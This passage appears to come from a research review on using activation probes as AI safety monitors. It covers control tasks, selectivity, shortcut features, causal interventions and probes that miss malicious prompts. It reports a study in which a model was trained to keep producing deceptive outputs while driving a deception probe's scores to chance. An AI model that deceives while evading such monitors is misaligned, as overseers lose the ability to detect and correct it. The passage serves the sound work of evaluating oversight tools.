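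An ordinary label shuffle doesn't measure a classifier's ability to memorise, because it makes the held-out labels unpredictable. In a control task, a classifier that has memorised the training words and their labels can still predict the held-out labels. A safety team could create a control task by giving each of its 400 prompts a random label and deliberately putting responses to the same prompt in both the training and test data. A high score would show that the probe can memorise prompts.

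Later researchers questioned what selectivity can establish. As Braun summarises their argument, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property computable from the input, so accuracy means little without a baseline. This applies to activations because the model computes them from the text. If a person can tell that a transcript is harmful by reading it, a powerful enough probe may detect that from the activations, even if the model never computed it.

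Control tasks don't detect shortcuts either. The length probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on the real labels and about 0.5 on random prompt labels, so it is highly selective. It has learned a simple rule about length without memorising anything.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe may learn something about harm that plays no part in the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers can add the probe's direction to the activations while the model is running, or remove the part of the activations that lies along it, and see whether the behaviour changes. They also need to try random directions of the same size, because any large enough change can disrupt a model.

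Braun cites experiments in which adding a direction changed a model's behaviour as predicted. Kumar describes a less reassuring study, in which Gupta and Jenner trained a model to keep producing deceptive outputs while lowering a probe's scores. The scores fell to chance, so the pattern the probe had learned to detect was not necessary for deception.

The malicious-prompt probes also did not capture all the information that the models could use. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on two malicious and two benign collections. They could recognise harmful requests in collections where the probes had missed most of them.

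A monitor can be useful without detecting a cause of the behaviour, as long as the feature it detects still correlates with harm in deployment. But a team that claims to have found a model's intention to deceive needs evidence from an intervention as well as a high AUROC.
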